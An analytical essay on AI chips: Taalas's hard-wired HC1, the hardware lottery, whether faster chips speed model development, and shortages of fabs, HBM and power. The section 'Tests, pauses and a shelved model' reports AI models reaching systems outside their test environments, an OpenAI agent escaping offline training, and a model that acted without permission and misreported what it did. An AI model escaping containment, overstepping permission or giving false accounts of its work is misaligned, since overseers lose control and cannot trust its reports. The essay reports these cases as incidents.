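Taalas, a Toronto company founded in 2023, took specialisation further with its first chip, the HC1, which contains Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and can't run any other model. According to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*, the chip has 53 billion transistors on 815 square millimetres, close to the maximum size for a single chip. TSMC makes it with an older 6-nanometre process. Taalas developed it with 24 people and $30 million.

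The chip stores its weights in mask ROM, a memory whose contents depend on the pattern the factory prints. According to AI Central's *Hardwired*, Taalas' chief executive, Ljubisa Bajic, claims that a single transistor can store four bits and do the associated multiplication. The whole chip has about 6.6 transistors per weight, including those in the ordinary on-chip memory for the KV cache.

These are the speeds heise online gives for one user of Llama 3.1 8B:

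| Hardware | Tokens per second |
|---|---|
| Taalas HC1 (company figure) | almost 17,000 |
| Cerebras | 1,936 |
| SambaNova | 916 |
| Groq | 609 |
| NVIDIA H200 | about 230 |

A GPU that reads its weights from HBM can't come close to the HC1's speed. To generate 17,000 tokens per second with 4-bit weights, it would have to read 4 gigabytes per token, or 68 terabytes per second, which is more than eight times the B200's bandwidth.

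The comparison with the H200 exaggerates the benefit of hard-wiring, though. The H200 reads 4.8 terabytes per second from memory, which allows at most 300 tokens per second with 16-bit weights but 1,200 with 4-bit ones. NVIDIA's figure of 230 tokens per second probably comes from a 16-bit test, while the HC1 uses a mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit weights. Part of the 73-fold advantage that Taalas claims is therefore due to lower precision. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*, whose author works for Taalas as a contractor, says the low precision also clearly reduces the model's quality. Taalas plans to use a standard 4-bit format in its second generation, the HC2.

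Outsiders have checked little besides the speed. heise online got almost 16,000 tokens per second from Taalas' public chatbot, and Financial Express' *Taalas HC1 AI chip hype explained* (2026) gives a range of 14,357 to 16,960. Taalas also claims a twentieth of the cost of a GPU system and a tenth of the power, but a chatbot test can't confirm either.

Users can still adjust the model with low-rank adapters (LoRA), each of which adds the product of two thin matrices to one of the large ones. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, an adapter of rank 16 has

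2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072

adjustable numbers, or 0.8% of the 16.8 million in the original. The HC1 keeps adapters in its ordinary on-chip memory. They are useful for teaching the model a style or a specialised task, but they can't give it the layers of a newer model.

Taalas has to make new chips for each new model, but only two of the chip's more than 100 layers change, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026). The Kaitchup says it takes about two months to turn a previously unseen model into working cards. The HC1 doesn't prove that timeline, because Llama 3.1 8B was 19 months old when Taalas presented the chip, and the company had to develop the underlying technology first. Hardwareluxx is sceptical in *Taalas HC1* because preparing a chip for manufacture and checking it normally take several months. Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves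 Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, also suspects a long lead time, because the move to 4-bit weights has to wait for the next generation.

Larger models are much harder to hard-wire. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters, so it would fill about 84 chips at the HC1's density. Each chip would hold different weights and need its own version of the two layers. DeepSeek R1 is also a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion parameters per token, so about 94% of the hard-wired weights would be unused for any given token. A GPU system also stores the unused experts, but it can use the same multipliers for every expert. Taalas has simulated a multi-chip system for this model and expects 12,000 tokens per second per user.

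SiliconANGLE reported that the HC2 is for models of about 20 billion parameters, while heise online reported plans to use it for a frontier model. Both could be right if one chip can hold 20 billion parameters.

AMD (2026) agreed in August to buy Taalas and completed the purchase on 17 November, according to *AMD-Aktie* (2026). AMD has not published the price. *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* reports a price of up to $2.9 billion, of which $1.4 billion depends on conditions, and Capital's *AMD cumpără Taalas pentru 2,9 miliarde de dolari* also gives about $2.9 billion. Even the unconditional $1.5 billion would be almost seven times the $220 million Taalas had raised from investors.

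AMD plans to use the technology alongside its Instinct GPUs but has not named a product or a date. Asianet Newsable's *AMD Buys Toronto AI Chip Startup Taalas* reports that AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, expects GPUs to keep most of the market because they can run newly developed models.

### The useful life of a hard-wired chip

Epoch AI found that the top place on its capabilities index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026. The median leader stayed there for about seven weeks. If Taalas can deliver cards two months after it receives the weights, the typical leader will have lost its place more than a week before the first card arrives, so the chip will be of no use to users who insist on the best model.

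Few users are that strict, because a new leader is often only slightly better than the old one. The best score on the index has been rising by 14 points a year. A user who accepts a gap of five points would be satisfied with a leading model for about 4.3 months after its release:

(5 / 14) × 12 months − 2 months of manufacture ≈ 2.3 months of use

A developer could gain time by sending the weights to the factory while safety tests are under way. But if the tests led to weight changes too big for an adapter, the chips would have to be scrapped.

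The chip can last much longer if an older model is good enough, for example to sort emails or extract data from forms. It then becomes obsolete when another system can do the same work more cheaply. Taalas gives its cost as 0.75 cents per million tokens. Cerebras was charging 10 cents for the same model in February, or 13 times as much. By Gundlach and colleagues' estimate, a given level of performance becomes 5 to 10 times cheaper each year. A 13-fold advantage would therefore last between

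log 13 / log 10 ≈ 1.1 years and log 13 / log 5 ≈ 1.6 years

from the model's release. After two months of manufacture, 11 to 17 months remain. This is probably generous to Taalas, because it compares one company's cost with another's price.

An owner who has already paid for the cards would keep them longer. A card drawing 250 watts uses about 0.004 kilowatt-hours to generate a million tokens, which costs 0.03 cents at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. If electricity were the only running cost, competitors would need roughly two and a half to three and a half years to undercut it.

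GPU owners face less of this problem because they can load a new model the day it comes out. Suppose a GPU stays in service for five years and a hard-wired card for one. The card's owner then has to buy five in succession, and Taalas's claimed 20-fold cost advantage shrinks to fourfold, unless that figure already includes the shorter life. A fourfold saving would still be attractive for a large, steady workload if the other claims are true.

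### The hardware lottery

Specialised chips could also affect which models researchers develop. Hooker, who doubts the returns to scaling, made this argument in an earlier essay, *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). In her terms, an idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

Hooker's main example is the neural network. Researchers had the essential methods by the 1980s, but the computers of the time were poorly suited to them. Neural networks became widely accepted only after 2012, when researchers trained them on GPUs, chips developed for video games. That year, one team used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that learnt to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs. Hooker warns that more specialised chips will make it more expensive to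 pursue ideas that don't fit them.

Recent language models provide several tests of this argument.

Mixture-of-experts models are a poor fit for GPUs. A model with 256 experts, of which eight are active per token, sends only 1/32 of the tokens to each expert. To give each expert the 300 or so tokens that keep an H100 busy, a server would have to process about 9,600 tokens together. Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google applied the method to language models in 2017, but it became common in leading open models only around 2024. The hardware may have delayed its adoption, but the method saves so much arithmetic that developers were willing to write complicated software for it.

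**Compressed attention** suits existing chips much better. DeepSeek's version, multi-head latent attention, stores 576 numbers per token in each layer, compared with 2,048 in Llama 3 70B. Using the compressed numbers takes extra arithmetic, but this is worthwhile on a GPU that is often limited by memory speed. A transformer-only chip might not benefit. If its attention circuits are designed for vectors of 128 numbers, as in Llama, they can't efficiently compare vectors of 576.

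**State-space models** such as Mamba replace the growing KV cache with a state of fixed size. For each token, the model updates the state h and computes an output y:

h(new) = A × h(old) + B × x

y = C × h(new)

Here x is the input, A determines what the model keeps, B what it adds and C what it reads out. Albert Gu and Tri Dao, who introduced Mamba in 2023, first computed these updates without the GPU's tensor cores. This was a serious handicap, because an H100 uses those cores to do matrix multiplication roughly 15 times faster than other arithmetic. For Mamba-2, in 2024, they simplified A to a single number per head, which let them rewrite most of the work as matrix multiplication and made the central step two to eight times faster. Of the four designs, this is the clearest support for Hooker, because the researchers changed the model to suit the chip. Developers now often combine such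 layers with attention. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, for example, uses a related method in three quarters of its layers.

**Diffusion language models** start with a block of masked or random tokens and improve many of them in each pass, so a GPU can use each weight for many tokens even when it serves only one user. The start-up Inception Labs claimed more than 1,000 tokens per second on H100s for its Mercury model in 2025. As far as outsiders know, no diffusion model has led Epoch AI's index, which suggests that a good fit with the hardware is not enough to put a model in the lead.

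### Would transformer-only chips slow the search for new designs?

Suppose a new architecture gives answers as good as a transformer's with half the computation. On GPUs, it would cost half as much to run. But if a transformer-only chip made transformers ten times cheaper, the new architecture, still running on GPUs, would cost five times as much as a transformer on that chip. Developers would have little reason to adopt the new architecture unless someone built a chip for it, and no one would want to build that chip until developers had adopted the architecture.

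The effect on research would be smaller at first. Transformer-only and hard-wired chips can't train models, so researchers would keep testing new designs on GPUs and TPUs. These chips also provide a negligible share of the world's computing power today. They would have to take over much of the work of running models before they could hold back a better design.

Supporters of transformer-only chips can reply that the transformer has lasted since 2017, longer than most chips stay in use. Etched took about three years to deliver its first rack. On the same schedule, a company that began in 2018 would have had its chip ready in 2021, and the leading language models would still be transformers five years later. Hooker could object that the transformer has lasted partly because it suits GPUs. That affects whether it is the best possible design, but a chip buyer only needs to know whether it will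 still be in use.

Newer language models are still called transformers, but the details of the design have changed a lot. A chip that could run only the transformers of 2018 would not have supported routing tokens to hundreds of experts or compressed attention, and that year's BERT model read at most 512 tokens at a time. The chip's designers would have had to keep much of it programmable for it to run later models.

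## Do faster chips bring new models sooner?

Even a chip that can run every new model shortens only the time developers spend waiting for computation. They also need time to choose ideas, write code, judge test results and fix the problems that tests reveal. Developers publish more about their spending than about how long each stage takes, but the spending shows which work uses the chips.

### Experiments, final runs and customers

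Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and $1.8 billion on serving users. The second figure excludes Microsoft's spending to run OpenAI's models in its own products. Only about a tenth of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research.

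Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they went public. There are newer figures for Anthropic. Epoch AI worked out the company's split for 2025 from press reports, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* did the same for the first half of 2026 from the company's IPO filing.

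| Developer and period | Research and development | Final runs' share of that | Serving users |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $1.8 billion |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | | $2.7 billion |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.9 billion | | at most $2.4 billion, plus up to $0.6 billion for free users |

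MiniMax's share is high partly because of its video models. Without them, the share falls to about 12%, though Denain and Wu call that a lower bound. Anthropic's research figure for 2026 includes its staff's use of Claude.

A chip that helped only with final training runs would therefore affect about a tenth of OpenAI's research spending, but it could have a much larger effect on how soon a model is finished. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5's training run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September 2024. By that estimate, the run took a quarter to almost half of a year but used less than a tenth of the year's research compute. Experiments cost more in total, but many can run at the same time.

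Some research spending also goes to idle chips. Denain and Wu point out that experiments use GPUs less efficiently than final runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. Faster chips don't reduce the time spent waiting.

Chips that only serve users can still help research indirectly, by freeing other chips. Anthropic calls its compute "a single, shared resource across all workloads". Suppose better inference chips halved the roughly $3 billion it spent on serving paying and free users in the first half of 2026. Putting the $1.5 billion saved into research would increase its research compute by a quarter. But Anthropic says that customers want more than it can serve, so it might sell the freed capacity instead.

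### Can researchers make up for missing compute?

If a good researcher could replace experiments with careful thought, faster chips would matter less. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far this is possible by estimating σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute. When σ is above 1, more researchers can make up for scarce compute, for instance by designing better small experiments. When σ is 0, research needs researchers and compute in fixed proportions, so adding researchers without adding compute achieves nothing.

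Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries in those years, so they looked at how strongly the companies responded:

log(research compute per employee) = σ × log(wage / price of compute) + constant

This gave σ = 2.58. When wages rose by 1% relative to the price of compute, companies used about 2.6% more compute per employee, which suggests that compute and employees are good substitutes. If both inputs have equal weight in the formula, doubling the number of researchers raises total research effort by 47% without any new chips.

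A second version of the model gave the opposite answer. Ideas that work in a small model can fail in a large one, so researchers need some tests close to full size, and those become more expensive as models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore counted experiments instead of compute:

near-frontier experiments = x × research compute / training compute of the frontier models

Here x is larger when researchers can learn more from small tests. In this version σ was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from 0. A σ of 0 would mean that researchers can't make up for missing experiments at all.

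Under the second version, faster chips speed up a developer's research only if the compute it puts into each new model grows more slowly than its total compute. If its chips become three times faster and it also puts three times the compute into its next model, both parts of the fraction triple, and it can run no more near-frontier experiments than before.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and they assumed that every company spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. The size of the ratio doesn't affect σ if it is constant, but a ratio that changed over time could distort both estimates, especially the second. Later work hasn't settled the matter. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic model of AI research, explicitly leaves out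 bottlenecks in experimental compute.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that major improvements in methods, such as the move from LSTMs (an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time) to transformers, saved proportionally more compute in larger models. Frontier developers gained efficiency by factors in the tens of thousands, while the gains for builders of small models were much closer to those from better hardware. A team that can train only small models may therefore underestimate how good an idea is.

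*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) turns this into an extreme but simple formula,

C = min(A, T) × T

where C is capability, A the quality of the algorithms and T the training compute. Start with A and T both at 1, so that C is 1. Tripling A alone leaves C at 1, because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithms. Tripling T alone raises C to 3, and tripling both raises it to 9. In such a world faster chips would be worth more than their own speed, because they would also make better methods pay off.

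The same paper offers another explanation of the data. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. With a fixed supply of chips, they might have looked for other methods and found them. DeepSeek-V3, which matched a Llama model with about a twelfth of the compute, shows that some improvements help without a larger training run.

### A twelve-month cycle

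Suppose a developer needs 12 months for a new model and spends eight of them waiting for chips. The split below is invented, but it shows what chips three times faster would do:

| Work | Months now | Months with faster chips |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 3 | 1 |
| Pre-training | 3 | 1 |
| Post-training, mainly reinforcement learning | 2 | 0.7 |
| Ideas, code and choice of data | 2 | 2 |
| Tests, repairs and release | 2 | 2 |
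| Total | 12 | 6.7 |

Amdahl's law gives the same result, a speed-up of

1 / (4/12 + (8/12)/3) = 1.8

Infinitely fast chips would shorten the cycle to four months. A chip that tripled only the speed of pre-training would shorten it to 10 months.

In practice, stages overlap, which usually makes the gain smaller. If the safety team prepares its tests during a three-month training run, cutting the run to one month won't make the tests ready any earlier.

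Chips three times faster would have cut roughly 60 to 110 days from GPT-4.5's main training run. But OpenAI released the model in February 2025, about five months after that run probably ended. Some of those months went into post-training, which also needs chips, but the public record doesn't show how much.

### Sooner or larger?

The calculation assumes that the developer wants the same model earlier, but developers have mostly not used faster hardware that way. At the rates Epoch AI measured for leading models, better chips and more of them made the hardware behind a training run about 77 times faster over five years. By the end of that period, a developer could have repeated a month-long run from the start of it in about nine hours. Instead, runs became about eight times longer.

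The larger model can be the better bargain. In the example, tripling the speed of the chips brings the same model out 5.3 months earlier. If the developer keeps its 12-month schedule, it can use three times the compute. Training compute for leading language models has been growing about fivefold a year, and at that rate a threefold increase normally takes

log 3 / log 5 ≈ 0.68 years

or a little over eight months. By this measure, keeping the schedule puts the developer eight months ahead, compared with five for an early release. It is a one-time gain, though, and competitors who buy the same chips get it too.

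A steady stream of better chips would have a different effect from a single jump. Take a fixed release date. A run that starts L years earlier has more time but uses older chips and methods. If these improve at a continuous rate g, the useful compute is proportional to

L × e^(−gL)

which is highest at L = 1/g. Epoch AI's limit of about nine months for a worthwhile run corresponds to a combined improvement of 3.8-fold a year. If better chips permanently raised that to fivefold, the best length would drop to 7.5 months. A one-time tripling multiplies the result for every L by the same amount, so it leaves the best length unchanged and simply makes the model larger.

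Recent increases in compute seem to have maintained the pace of progress rather than raised it. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Anthropic's compute for training, research and internal use grew about fivefold between the first halves of 2025 and 2026. Meanwhile, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has kept rising at about the same rate, although the index can't show what would have happened with less compute.

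Developers sometimes choose an earlier release over more training. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI could have trained GPT-5 more but probably released it sooner because of strong market pressure.

### Why faster answers speed up training

In reinforcement learning, training speed depends partly on how quickly the model generates tokens. *RollPacker* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which the trainer updates the weights only after every rollout in a round is finished and scored. The next round cannot start until the weights are updated.

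Several teams have timed these steps. *SRT* (2026), *EfficientRollout* (2026), *SortedRL* (2026) and *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) propose ways to make the process more efficient on GPUs. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) is a survey that includes its own measurements.

| Source | Model or task | Share spent on rollouts |
|---|---|---|
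| *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* | Qwen3-14B on 64 H200 GPUs | about 42% |
| *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* | ordinary and long reasoning | 49% and 58% |
| *EfficientRollout* | Qwen2.5-7B | 58 to 71% |
| *SRT* | Qwen2.5-1.5B, four training methods | 65% on average |
| *SortedRL* | answers of up to 16,000 tokens | up to 70% |

The 42% is calculated from a test in which a method that generated three times as many rollouts as the standard one took 1.83 times as long per step. If rollout time tripled and nothing else changed, rollouts took 0.83/2, or about 42%, of a standard step. The test spread the rollouts over 64 copies of the model, and the share would be higher for models too large for one GPU. The survey also cites earlier measurements of 70%, 85% and, for very long answers, more than 90%.

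By Amdahl's law, tripling the speed of rollouts would make reinforcement learning 1.4 to 2.5 times faster if rollouts take 42% to 90% of its time. In the 12-month example, if reinforcement learning filled the two months of post-training and rollouts took 65% of that time, the developer would save about 26 days.

A few long answers cause much of the delay. In one step with Llama 3.1 8B, *EfficientRollout* found that half of the answers were ready after 10 seconds and 99% after 30 seconds, but the last one took 123 seconds. The GPUs spent three quarters of the time on the last 1% of answers. With few answers left, the time to finish the step depends on how fast the hardware can generate a single answer.

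Chips built for fast decode help most in this situation. By OpenAI's figures, Jalapeño generated tokens about four times as fast as the GB300 for one user of DeepSeek R1. If the same ratio applied to the last 93 seconds of the Llama step, those seconds would fall to 23, and the whole set of rollouts would take 53 seconds instead of 123. Buying more GPUs wouldn't help much, because the model would still have to generate the last answer one token at a time.

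The inference chip also needs the new weights after every update, but copying them takes little time. A link of 100 gigabytes per second can copy 70 gigabytes in 0.7 seconds, while *SortedRL* reports that one round of rollouts with a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model typically takes 15 to 20 minutes. Precision could be a bigger problem. If the inference chip rounds the weights to 4 bits, the rollouts come from a slightly different model than the one being trained.

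Software can reduce idle GPU time without new hardware. A developer can let the trainer start before the last answers arrive, but the model then learns from answers that an older version of it wrote. This can make training less effective, so many developers wait for the last answers instead.

Models also generate training data outside reinforcement learning, as they did for Olmo 3. Each read of the weights can serve thousands of independent answers, and nobody is waiting for any particular one. Cost per token therefore matters much more than speed for one user, and older or cheaper chips can be used.

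### Rollouts on a hard-wired chip

Taalas's HC1 generates text faster than any of the chips in the earlier comparison, but reinforcement learning changes the model's weights after every round of rollouts. Taalas needs about two months to make cards for a new model. In that time, a training run with rounds of 15 to 20 minutes could update the weights thousands of times, so the first cards would arrive with outdated weights.

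A developer could partly avoid this problem by training only an adapter and reloading it after each update. That would not work for a developer that wants to change all the weights or is still developing the base model.

A hard-wired chip could also run models that stay fixed during training, such as the reward model that scores the rollouts. But *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) points out that a typical reward model reads each answer in a single pass and writes nothing, so it takes a negligible share of each step's time. A judge that writes out its reasoning before scoring would take longer and gain more from such a chip.

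Generating synthetic data is the best fit for chips like the HC1, because the model that generates it can stay the same for months. At 17,000 tokens per second each, 100 HC1 cards would produce a trillion tokens in about a week. But the HC1's model is small and old, which makes it a poor source of training data. The chip would have to contain a much stronger model to be useful for training the next leading one.

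### Tests, pauses and a shelved model

In 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI lost time to problems that faster chips could not have solved. Anthropic delayed pre-training a new frontier model by more than a month to better protect its weights from theft, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Anthropic said in a filing that training a frontier model can take weeks or months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), so the delay may have been as long as some training runs.

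Anthropic also paused its riskier reinforcement-learning tasks and some cybersecurity tests. In earlier tests, four of its models had reached real computer systems outside the test environment, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. Faster decoding could shorten such sessions, but people still have to find out what went wrong and decide when it is safe to continue.

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training that was supposed to work offline found a way to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI then suspended training of its most capable models.

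OpenAI resumed training its frontier models on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI let teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems and fixed the weaknesses they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that it also barred internet access during training.

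An interruption of fixed length takes up a larger share of a shorter cycle. Eleven days are 3% of a 12-month cycle but more than 5% of a 6.7-month cycle. For a one-month delay, the share rises from 8% to 15%.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but internal tests found that it sometimes continued with a task without asking for permission and gave false accounts of what it had done. At the end of September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. OpenAI had already trained the model, so faster training would only have brought the same test results sooner.

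OpenAI still intended to use GPT-6.1 Astra as a base for more reinforcement learning and for later GPT-6 models, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026). On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, two and a half to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 would have come out. OpenAI says the new model scores 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost (Rojas, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, 2026).

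If OpenAI did build GPT-6.2 on the shelved model, chips that generate rollouts faster could have shortened the additional training. They would have helped less with the other part of the plan InfoCity describes, which was to investigate why GPT-6.1 had behaved as it did.

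## Do new kinds of chip escape the shortages of factories, memory and power?

In 2026, chip factories and memory makers had more orders than they could fill, and data-centre construction had its own bottlenecks. A new kind of hardware avoids these limits only if it needs less of whatever is scarce. Chips that generate rollouts twice as fast don't help a developer who can't buy enough of them or lacks the data-centre capacity to run them.

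| | Chip factories | Advanced packaging | HBM | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | newest processes | yes | yes | yes |
| Most ASICs | newest processes | yes | yes | yes, sometimes less per token |
| Hard-wired chips | older process for the HC1 | not for attaching HBM | no | yes, less per token by the maker's figures |
| Photonic processors | older processes for the optics, newer ones for the electronics | yes | usually, or other electronic memory | yes, savings unproven |

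### TSMC's production lines

TSMC, which makes nearly all leading AI chips outside China, is short of capacity both to produce processors on its 3-nanometre lines and to package them. Packaging mounts each processor beside its HBM stacks on a shared base, using a method called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate).

NVIDIA's Rubin, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium3 and AMD's MI350X all moved to the 3-nanometre process at about the same time. SemiAnalysis estimates that AI chips took just under 60% of the process's output in 2026 and will take 86% in 2027, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* (2026). Part of the increase comes from capacity that smartphone chips no longer use, because expensive memory has weakened phone sales. After 2027, there will be little smartphone capacity left to switch to AI chips.

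New factories take years to start production. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in July that a new generation of manufacturing needs five to seven years to go from development to high volume (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). Another factory for an existing process is quicker. In October, TSMC added a 3-nanometre plant in Tainan to its plans and expects production to start in the first half of 2028, according to 聯合新聞網 (*台積電法說會／全年美元營收估增44% AI 需求強勁、2奈米加速放量*, 2026).

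Packaging was even tighter in July, when Wei said it was limiting his customers' growth. NVIDIA had secured about 60% of the year's CoWoS capacity, Broadcom 15% and AMD 11%, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that TSMC's two newest processes and CoWoS were still in short supply, with NVIDIA and Apple holding most of the capacity.

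The packaging shortage may ease first. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* cites industry estimates that put TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity at just over 106,000 wafers a month in 2026, and a target of 227,000 in 2027. The research firm DIGITIMES expects customers to need 2.165 million wafers in 2027, or about 180,000 a month, according to 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. TSMC could catch up with that demand before the end of 2027 if it meets its target. But analysts quoted in 聯合新聞網's *TPU、AWS 需求強勁 法人上修台積電 CoWoS 產能預估* expected only 180,000 a month by then, which would leave no spare capacity.

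Packages are also getting bigger. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap* (2026), today's largest package has 5.5 times the area a lithography machine can print at once, and the one planned for 2028 has 14 times that area. By area alone, a wafer has room for at most 14 of today's largest packages or five of the 2028 ones. Each larger package will contain much more computing power, so the number of packages will understate the growth in computing power.

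### What an extra TPU displaces

GPUs and custom AI chips compete for the same production lines. Wei said in July that both use the same leading-edge technologies, as do CPUs, and that TSMC works with customers to divide the wafers among them.

SemiAnalysis has calculated that the wafers from a quarter of TSMC's 3-nanometre smartphone production could instead make about 700,000 Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million of Google's TPU v7 chips, also known as Ironwood. Multiplying these numbers by each chip's specifications gives the totals a buyer would get from each option. The 8-bit speed used for Rubin is half its 4-bit training speed.

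| From the same wafers | 700,000 Rubin GPUs | 1.5 million Ironwood TPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit arithmetic (10²¹ operations per second) | 12 | 7 |
| Combined memory bandwidth (million TB/s) | 15 | 11 |
| HBM needed (million GB) | 202 | 288 |

The TPUs would do less arithmetic and need 43% more HBM. Ironwood is a 2025 design, so the comparison favours NVIDIA, but Google's newer chips have the same weakness. A TPU 8i needs as much HBM as a Rubin GPU but has less than a third of its 4-bit arithmetic speed. Google's chips save money, but they don't get more computing out of a limited supply of wafers or memory.

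ASICs only partly displace GPUs, because total capacity is growing. DIGITIMES forecasts shipments of 26 million high-end AI chips in 2027, 64.5% more than in 2026, according to 聯合新聞網's *2027年高階AI加速器突破2500萬顆 ASIC出貨首超GPU*. It expects ASIC shipments to rise by 111%, to 15.3 million, and to exceed GPU shipments for the first time. That leaves 10.7 million GPUs, about 25% more than in 2026. Without the extra ASICs, TSMC could make more GPUs, though probably not one for each ASIC, because a Rubin GPU takes about twice as much wafer area as an Ironwood TPU.

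ASIC buyers are also bringing in new suppliers. DIGITIMES expects Amazon to package some Trainium3 chips with Intel's EMIB technology in the first half of 2027, and Google to use it for a later TPU in 2028. EMIB joins chips with small silicon bridges inside the circuit board of the package, so these ASICs won't take CoWoS capacity away from GPUs, though they will still need HBM.

### Memory may stay short for longer

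HBM takes roughly three times as much wafer capacity as the same amount of ordinary memory, and SemiAnalysis expects that ratio to rise to nearly four with HBM4. Every additional stack of HBM therefore reduces the supply of memory for phones and PCs.

Forecasts of when the shortage will end differ by several years:

| Source | Forecast |
|---|---|
| International Energy Agency | HBM short until at least the end of 2027 |
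| UBS | all DRAM, the type of memory that includes HBM, short until at least the second quarter of 2028 |
| SK Hynix | memory shortage could last through 2030 |

The first forecast is in Patel and Singh's review. UBS's is in TechCentral's *More bad news for memory prices* (2026), which also reports a prediction by SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, that 2027 will be the worst year for supply in the industry's history. SK Hynix is NVIDIA's largest memory supplier and profits from high prices, so it has an interest in making memory sound scarce. But its customers have backed that view with contracts. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that in October, long-term agreements already covered more than half of the company's production capacity for 2027 and 2028.

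Maruccia's *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand* cites analysts who expect supply to cover only about 60% of HBM demand at the end of 2027. According to the article, manufacturers could close the gap by raising output 12% a year, but the research firm Counterpoint expects growth of 7.5%. Growth of 12% a year could not close a 40% gap in two years, so these rates probably refer to all memory rather than HBM alone.

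### Power

The International Energy Agency expects data centres to use about 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from 485 in 2025. That is an increase in average power from 55 gigawatts to 108. Broadcom alone expects to sell 32 gigawatts of computing equipment by early 2028, equal to 60% of that increase. Some of it will replace older machines, and equipment rarely draws its full rated power. Even so, either the forecast is too low or buyers will struggle to get power for some of this equipment.

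TSMC is spending more than $60 billion on new capacity in 2026 and doesn't want its chips to sit in warehouses, so it has good reason to check that data centres will be ready for them. In October, Wei said that the company had sent teams to the United States to check construction and power supply, and that cloud companies were ready, but TSMC gave no figures. Investors were less confident. SK Hynix's shares had fallen by half since the middle of the year, partly over fears that construction bottlenecks would slow AI spending.

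#### One gigawatt of better chips, or two of ordinary ones

When power is the limit, a more efficient chip can substitute for a new power connection. By OpenAI's figures, Jalapeño processes 1.9 times as many tokens per watt as NVIDIA's GB200 on GPT-OSS 120B. The table applies this comparison to one gigawatt. The first column counts only the chips' rated power, and the second counts the power of whole racks, which is 1,250 watts per Jalapeño and about 1,670 watts per GB200. Neither column includes cooling.

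| Tokens per second | Chips alone | Whole racks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GW of GB200s | 45 billion | 32 billion |
| 1 GW of Jalapeños | 85 billion | 48 billion |
| 2 GW of GB200s | 90 billion | 65 billion |

By the chips' ratings, Jalapeño provides almost as much as a second gigawatt would. Suppose that the second gigawatt takes a year to arrive. After T years, the GPU owner has done 2T − 1 gigawatt-years of work, while the Jalapeño owner has done the equivalent of 1.9T. The GPU owner catches up only when

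2T − 1 = 1.9T, so T = 10 years

which is longer than either chip is likely to stay in use. With whole racks, the advantage falls to about 1.5 times, and the GPU owner catches up after roughly two years.

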